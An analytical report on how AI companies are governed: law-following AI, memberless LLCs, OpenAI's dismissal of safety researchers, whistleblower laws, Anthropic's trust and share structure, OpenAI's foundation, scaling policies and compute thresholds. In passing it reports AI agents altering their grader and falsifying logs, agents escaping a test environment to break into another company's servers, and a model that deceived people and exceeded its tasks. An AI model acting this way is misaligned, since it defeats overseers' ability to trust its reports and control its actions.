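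Here the similarity between copies becomes an advantage, because if the model reliably refuses to falsify a test, an executive can't look for a more pliable copy, as he might look for a more pliable engineer. But some laws are unclear. A model that had to obey export law, for example, would have to decide whether remote use counts as an export. Obeying the law also wouldn't prevent recklessness that is legal, and the same gap limits the Caremark duty.

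A greater weakness is that a frontier developer trains the model that is supposed to refuse it. Developers already make versions with reduced safeguards for testing, and one could do the same for its own projects. Anthropic's published rules and Microsoft's draft code of conduct both forbid their models to resist correction or shutdown. This sensibly protects against a model that goes wrong, but it also means that a refusal lasts only until someone retrains the model. Law-following AI would therefore restrain a company that rents its models more than one that makes them, unless outsiders could check which version the developer was using.

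Automation could also give investigators better records. AI agents work largely in text and code, which a company can store and another AI can read in full, whereas human auditors usually examine a sample. But the records need protection from the agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel's report, recount that agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs during OpenAI's internal evaluations between May and July 2026. They conclude that separate monitoring software should write the log. Even an accurate log helps only if someone the executive doesn't control can read it.

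### Companies without human members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how a company might operate with no people in it. His method used the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form that has "members" instead of shareholders and needs no board. A founder sets up an LLC and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a particular program's output. The founder then withdraws, leaving a legal entity that the program controls. Many state statutes dissolve an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the agreement could override that rule in some states. Alternatively, two such companies could own each other.

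The program would not become a legal person, but it could use the company's legal powers. IMD quotes a list of these powers by another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, including owning property, making contracts, hiring lawyers and spending money on political campaigns. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that such companies would do best in crime, where having nobody to imprison is a particular advantage. He also thought governments would struggle to ban them. American states compete for company registrations, companies can easily move between states, and officials often don't know who controls a company.

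A court could fine such a company, seize its assets or dissolve it. Prosecutors could charge a founder who had designed it to commit crimes, and anyone it hired who knowingly took part. They would have a harder time prosecuting a founder who had died or had honestly expected the software to obey the law.

Critics doubt that the scheme would survive in court. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that critics overestimated how easy it is to challenge a structure that satisfies the letter of a statute. He added that the scheme might need to work in only one jurisdiction.

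The dispute may matter less than it seems, because a company can get much the same result with one human member who approves whatever the software proposes, and this would satisfy a law requiring a human owner. ECGI instead suggests remedies that address the harm. One is strict liability, under which the company pays without proof of fault, combined with compulsory insurance. The other is unlimited liability for shareholders in proportion to their holdings, which would fail if there were no shareholders. Insurance looks more promising, because an insurer has its own money at risk and can refuse to cover software it doesn't understand. According to the essay, the first fully automated companies will probably be subsidiaries with very limited functions, in which case there would also be a parent company to sue.

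### The dismissals of October 2026

Most AI-enabled corporations still have employees who could object, but a few employees have far less leverage than the 700 who threatened to leave OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Korbak was METR's technical contact and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

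OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it gave no public details. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that the company suspected them of leaking model designs.

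The researchers denied sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they wrote, she told the executive within minutes.

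The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has good reason to protect its model designs, and disappearing messages would make a suspected leak harder to investigate. But the researchers' work included contact with outsiders, and they wrote that they were applying OpenAI's policies while the company was still developing them. Whatever the motive, employees who have to guess which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

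Raising a concern internally doesn't always work. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, citing a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

### What whistleblower laws protect

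The United States has no single whistleblower law. Protection for private employees generally depends on reporting a particular kind of offence (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). An employee who warns that a model is dangerous often has no protection if the model is lawful. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in a 2024 open letter. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

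California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes somewhat further. It protects employees of frontier developers who warn of a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger by chance may fall outside it. It also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, which leaves out reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

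A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues judged these the strongest proposals so far. In the European Union, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report that a company has breached the Act, which again ties protection to illegality.

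### A named owner for each decision

Whistleblower laws help after somebody has noticed a problem and decided to risk reporting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to make an objection part of the decision itself. Before releasing a model or setting agents to work, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would add the result later. One named senior person would own the decision, and the challenger's pay and promotion could not depend on the plan going ahead. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, but the challenger's name would stay confidential.

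California already has a narrower rule with a similar aim. Its "No Robo Bosses Act", which the governor signed in autumn 2026, bars companies from letting AI alone discipline or dismiss a worker (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*).

Human review is difficult to scale. A person who spends five minutes on each decision can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so a firm whose agents made 10,000 decisions a day would need more than a hundred reviewers. *Who Can Say No?* proposes avoiding some of this work by making people responsible for the instruction rather than each act that follows from it. Every agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. This rule seems useful and easy to apply. In one survey for a company that sells control tools, 82 percent of organisations had found unapproved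 agents running, though the paper treats the figure as rough.

Naming an employee as the owner of a decision can also give a false impression of control. If the employee has neither the time to understand the decision nor the power to stop it, naming them mostly gives the company someone to blame. To guard against this, the paper proposes judging owners by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not by whether the decision turned out well. It notes that people judged by results would avoid risky decisions, as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate down.

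The evidence for the proposal is thin, consisting of theory and fifty older practices, from football referees to bank supervision, which the authors chose as illustrations. They concede that the theory doesn't establish that their measures would work. Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The 2023 crisis suggests a limit to the proposal, since everyone knew which directors had dismissed Altman, but the directors still couldn't enforce the decision.

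A named owner also cannot act on a danger that nobody has yet understood. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. An owner who reviewed the evidence in May might reasonably have signed a decision to continue.

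## Charters, trusts and foundations that protect a public mission

Founders who worry about commercial pressure can write a public purpose into a company's charter and give someone outside the business the power to defend it. Anthropic has given this power to a trust, and OpenAI has given it to a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. A charter's wording cannot protect a mission on its own. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last.

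### What Delaware law requires of directors

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend money on the public good if they can plausibly link it to shareholders' long-term interests, but they lose most of that freedom when they sell the company for cash. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought he would be bad for public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that worry against the price.

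The duty to balance protects directors who choose restraint, but it seldom compels restraint from directors who would rather pursue profit. Under Delaware's statute, directors satisfy the duty if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of sound judgment could have approved. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should receive. A board would therefore probably pass this test whether it released a risky model after a serious discussion or held the model back.

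Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. Together they must own at least 2 percent of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading was expected to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, about 24,100 shares are enough to sue. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that values the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, and 2 percent of that would be $30 billion. Listing the shares therefore makes it possible for a small pension fund, or a few hundred investors who pool their holdings, to sue.

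A hospital harmed by the company's model still could not sue the directors under this law, because they owe no legal duty to the people whose interests they weigh. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the legal form gives its board latitude without making directors accountable to anyone but shareholders, and gave this as a reason for adding a trust.

The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, but by default it chooses the measures. Shareholders can also vote to give up public benefit status. Since 2020, this has required only a simple majority vote on a proposal from the board, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Musk's AI company xAI was a public benefit corporation under Nevada law but had given up that status by May 2024, and the public found out more than a year later.

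There is little experience with public benefit corporations as large as Anthropic. The listed ones that ABC News names, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected the real test to come when the public benefit became costly.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's prospectus divides control among holders of five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

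| Holder | Shares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share, with no claim on profits | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a company they own | One Class F share, with no claim on profits | 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes, which is enough to elect the other three directors |
| Public investors, and founders' and employees' ordinary holdings | Class A | The remaining 49.9 percent |
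| Employees other than the founders | Class E, with no claim on profits | Votes on a few matters, including some disputes over one trust-elected director |
| Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Class N | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists so that people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its board. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the outside lawyers who drafted the trust explain that Anthropic wanted to commit itself to safety while still earning profits for investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The trust can have five trustees and had four in October: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a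 national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees is known for work in that field. A defender could answer that trustees only choose directors, which takes independence and good judgement about people. In that case, someone on the board has to understand the safety evidence. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors.

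The trust's majority on the seven-seat board is also weaker than it looks, because the trust does not fully control one of its four seats. ifeng's *Anthropic Is About to Go Public* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that when the trust chooses this "designated" director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the charter lets the board's nominating committee refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. The trust can therefore freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders choose, and the employees may decide the seventh. This fits Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

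Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires the members of that committee to be independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. She would still need support on the committee to block the trust's choice. The employees would then decide, and they might well care about safety, but many also own shares.

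The trust has not always filled its board seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. For at least five months, the board was split between three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, when the trust could have had a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the listing.

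Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, and each could give away 98 percent and still keep a say over the Class F share. A smaller stake weakens their financial motive to release a dangerous model, but they would also lose less if they ran the company badly.

If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so no single election could replace all its members. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so its influence should grow as founders leave.

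### How the trust could change or end

In 2023 Anthropic let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained seats, and reports before the listing put it at 85 percent. In June, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard Law School paper that compared this power to a kill switch and rated Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's. One argument for the power is that trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or pursue a cause of their own, and without this power nobody else could remove them. But investors might also use it when the trust was doing its job and costing them money.

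The public accounts of the listing do not establish that the 85 percent rule still applies. The October charter contained no such override. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of other shareholders agreed. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust lay in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. In Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, founders and employees can overrule the trust but investors cannot, which suggests a different system.

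Even if the rule did survive, the listing would have changed its effect. If the rule counted general shareholder votes, neither the founders nor outside investors could end the trust alone. Class A holders have 49.9 percent of those votes, so outside investors could not reach 85 percent without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes.

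Stokel-Walker likewise found that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission ends up holding the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL, but that would leave only the lenient duty that Delaware imposes on every public benefit corporation.

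Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". He also called it a gamble on the character of the five people chosen to oversee consequential decisions. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about their independence.

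### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. On paper, the foundation is in a stronger position than Anthropic's trust, which elects four directors and can face a challenge over one of them.

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of California and Delaware before it could restructure. Its memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms the foundation's power over directors and gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.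 This commitment goes well beyond Delaware law, under which directors are to balance the two.

Many of the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, so a foundation director who thinks the company's board has acted recklessly may have to vote to remove himself and his colleagues. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thought the settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she doubted that directors with both roles could ignore the money: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also grows wealthier as its 26 percent stake rises in value, whereas Anthropic's trust gains nothing from a higher share price.

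One advantage of shared directors is that they see the company's papers and hear its executives argue, while a fully separate foundation might learn about a problem only after a release. OpenAI has tried to combine some separation with some access. Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Such observers can keep the foundation informed without sharing responsibility for the company's profits, so it would make sense to have more of them.

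The memorandum could also change. Fortune quotes a prediction that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. They could refuse, but both are elected politicians who would be deciding the terms on which one of the country's largest companies raised money.

### Companies without a guardian

Meta has neither a trust nor a foundation. Mark Zuckerberg is its chairman and chief executive, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes although he owns only about an eighth of the company. He can replace any director who opposes him. Investors often accept this kind of control. According to Jay Ritter, a finance professor cited by Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with this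 structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These returns are evidence against the worry that founder control costs investors money, but they don't measure its effects on people outside the company.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. The laboratory's leaders can argue for caution, but Alphabet can overrule them, replace them and set their budget. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure to protect their work from commercial control, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's directors owe duties under ordinary company law, with no public purpose to weigh against the share price.

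### Promises to pause

None of these structures defines when a model is too dangerous to release. Companies do that in safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards required at each level of capability. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them, although some states now require large developers to publish them.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle. People in the field compared this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. A longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times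 that the policy bound the company in the same way.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed most of the limits it had placed on itself. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the change, arguing that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors pressed ahead. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus in the same way, as committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators but to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

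In April 2025, OpenAI made a narrower change that allowed it to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the move, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

Kaplan's argument has some force. If a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the careless one still builds the dangerous model, and the careful company has less money and influence to respond. But each developer can make the same argument about the others. A promise that lapses when rivals press ahead offers little protection in a race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The old promise had a weakness too, because Anthropic could change it with the board's agreement. Earlier versions of the policy required the company to consult the trust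 about changes, but not to obtain its consent.

### A failed test and a rival's launch

Suppose a company has a finished model that would earn billions of dollars. A week before launch, a test suggests that the model hides some of its actions from the people supervising it. Fixing this would take two months, and a rival plans to release its own model in ten days.

| Company | Who may stop the release | Who may overrule them | Who would know about the test |
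|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive or the board | The board can overrule the chief executive; the trust can replace directors, but cannot give them orders | Testing staff and executives; directors and trustees if someone tells them |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or the foundation's safety committee | Executives cannot lift the committee's halt; the foundation's board could in principle change the committee | The internal safety group, the chief executive, and the committee if it receives the results |
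| Meta | Zuckerberg, or a manager he supports | Nobody can overrule Zuckerberg in practice | Testing staff and those they report to |
| Google DeepMind | The laboratory's leaders or Alphabet's | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Testing staff, the laboratory's leaders, and Alphabet if they report it |

Anthropic's structure would protect its chief executive if he wanted to delay a launch. Public investors could not vote him out, and a shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would have a weak case. If he wanted to go ahead with the launch, much would depend on how quickly others found out. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board. The directors could still intervene, but only with a majority, and an empty trust seat could leave them tied.

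The trust would probably be too slow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It could appoint or remove directors, but the new board would then have to act before the launch. If the nominating committee objected to the trust's choice for the designated seat, the employees would have to vote as well. The October charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A similar duty to report every failed safety test to the trustees would take little effort to meet and give them time to use their power.

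Anthropic's current safety policy might not require a delay either. It has two conditions for slowing down, and one is that the company is leading the race. With a rival ten days from launch, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it was not.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the result and recommend safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, would then decide whether to launch. The foundation's safety committee could stop him without first replacing any directors, which makes OpenAI's formal check faster than Anthropic's. The rival's plans would not trigger the exception in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which applied only after another company had released a system without comparable safeguards.

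But the committee can halt a launch only if it learns of a problem in time, so it depends on staff to run the test honestly and on executives to pass on the result before the launch. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made some employees more careful about whom they talk to. A halt would also invite the kind of pressure from staff and investors that defeated the board in 2023, although they would accept a two-month delay much more easily than the loss of a chief executive.

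At Meta and Google DeepMind, a few executives would decide whether to delay a launch. They might well choose to wait, since a scandal could hurt the company more than a late launch would, but nobody with a separate duty to the public could require them to.

### The model OpenAI shelved

A similar case occurred in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

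This is good evidence that developers will not always release a profitable model. OpenAI held one back while the leading companies were overtaking one another within weeks. Jain's explanation also shows that an internal standard can affect a decision even when no law enforces it.

The decision to hold back the model is weaker evidence of the foundation's power. Jain referred to the company's standards, not to an order from the safety committee, and OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive hold back a model on his own authority. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Two months earlier it had revealed that its agents had broken into another company's servers, and customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. It would have been harder to give up a model that deceived only its safety testers and otherwise did excellent work for paying customers.

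The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about six weeks after news broke that it had shelved the earlier model. No company has yet had to keep a finished model off the market for a year while its rivals sold better ones.

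## Whether the law should cover the company, the model or the use

AI companies can loosen their own safety policies, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, but they cannot change a law themselves. Lawmakers who want to bind AI developers have to choose a trigger, the fact that brings someone under the law. Entity-based regulation depends on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. Model-based regulation depends on a property of an individual model, usually the amount of computing used to train it. Use-based regulation depends on what someone does with AI, such as screening job applicants, regardless of who built the software.

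A law can impose duties that have little to do with what brings a company under it. For example, it could apply only to companies that have trained a very large model, but require them to vet their staff and guard their research secrets.

### The case for covering the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that rules against the most serious AI risks should apply to large developers. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote the proposal for law-following AI.

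They first argue that the amount of computing used to train a model, the usual trigger for regulating it, is a weak one. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its supporters meant the number as a rough stand-in for the generation after GPT-4, since no research had found that models above it were especially dangerous. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which reasons through a problem before answering and does better when it has more computing power for that reasoning. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

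A law could apply based on a model's dangerous abilities, such as a tendency to deceive people. But researchers disagree about how to measure these abilities, and the abilities may appear partway through training, when a model is hardest to assess. A developer would also have a reason not to look for an ability if finding it brought the company under the law. This is a strong objection because the public still relies on developers to discover most of these problems.

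A rule about the properties of each model would not cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A thief might steal a poorly guarded research method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons might work with a weaker model that has that knowledge.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that use-based law could fill the gap, since a customer can't detect or repair a deceptive tendency that a model acquired in training. They also thought such laws would burden far more people. Under HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered in early 2025, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. This example shows a problem with loose drafting more than with use-based law in general, since a narrower bill could have covered only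 software that decides whom to hire.

They argued for regulating companies because companies change more slowly than models, and because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. They compared banks with drug makers. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because its maker changes a procedure, so a regulator can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its controls fail, so supervisors watch the whole bank. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, because it faces new attacks all the time and depends on its developer's continuing work.

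Under one sample trigger, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research towards AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. A covered company could then report at regular intervals on any major new capability, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a "new" one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and the proposal leaves open the options of counting only spending on computing or combining a spending test with a model test.

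Ball and Ramakrishnan considered two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay below the limit. Courts already know how to look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and with so few firms at the frontier the split would be easy to spot. The second, that dangerous abilities could spread to small developers, is harder to answer. They thought the largest companies would still need special rules, but admitted that they had no very good answer for everyone else.

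Spending is also a proxy. If AI makes research cheaper, a developer might reach the frontier for less than $1 billion, while a wasteful one could spend more and remain behind. But spending is easier to check than training compute, because auditors already examine large companies' accounts. Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes a similar approach, without a compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would apply to a developer that spent $100 million or more over the previous year, if at least $5 million went on one model.

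### How compute thresholds work

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications (floating-point operations, or FLOPs). A compute threshold refers to the total number of these operations, however quickly the chips perform them. To estimate the total, engineers often multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of word fragments the model processes in training. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is just below California's threshold of 10^26 and nine times the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

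The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it has become harder to define. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It does not count the computing a finished model uses to work through a question, which was part of what made o1 so capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan also asked whether the total should include failed runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data.

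A model above the computing threshold might discover a better training method, which its developer could use to build a stronger successor with less computing. That successor may fall below the threshold. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^25 in a little over two years.

Anthropic has already released powerful models below California's threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, as California's does. Most of the year's Claude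 models would therefore not count as frontier models under SB 53. Another user replied that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, might still exceed the threshold.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes Kaplan's comparison of three older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, largely because their later training differed. Kaplan warned that limiting only the first stage could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

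Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because it believes it trains its models more efficiently, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would raise costs for smaller developers and favour richer ones, and put the leading models at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection would be strong if compute were the law's only test. If the law covered only developers with high revenue or spending, the lower threshold would mostly add models from companies that can afford to comply.

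California cannot adjust its threshold quickly. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them, according to the department's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to SB 53 removed a provision letting the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

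### What the laws require

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union sets more of the duties itself.

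| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Incident reports | Penalties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
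| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Register with the state; publish a safety framework | Within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 | Required for critical safety incidents | Civil penalties | 1 January 2027 |
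| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with stricter rules above 10^25 operations | Document the model and respect copyright; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and secure it | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

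European fines can be much larger than California's. At annual revenue of $65 billion, the rate Anthropic had reached in July 2026, California's $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue, while the EU's 3 percent is nearly $2 billion. But California makes more information public. DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish reports on their websites, whereas the EU requires them to make similar disclosures to regulators.

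Most of the duties in California's law apply model by model, although its revenue test makes it look like entity-based regulation. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. The Act encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. So a developer can be fully subject to the law and still release a powerful model that falls outside most of it. The whistleblower section is broader because it covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

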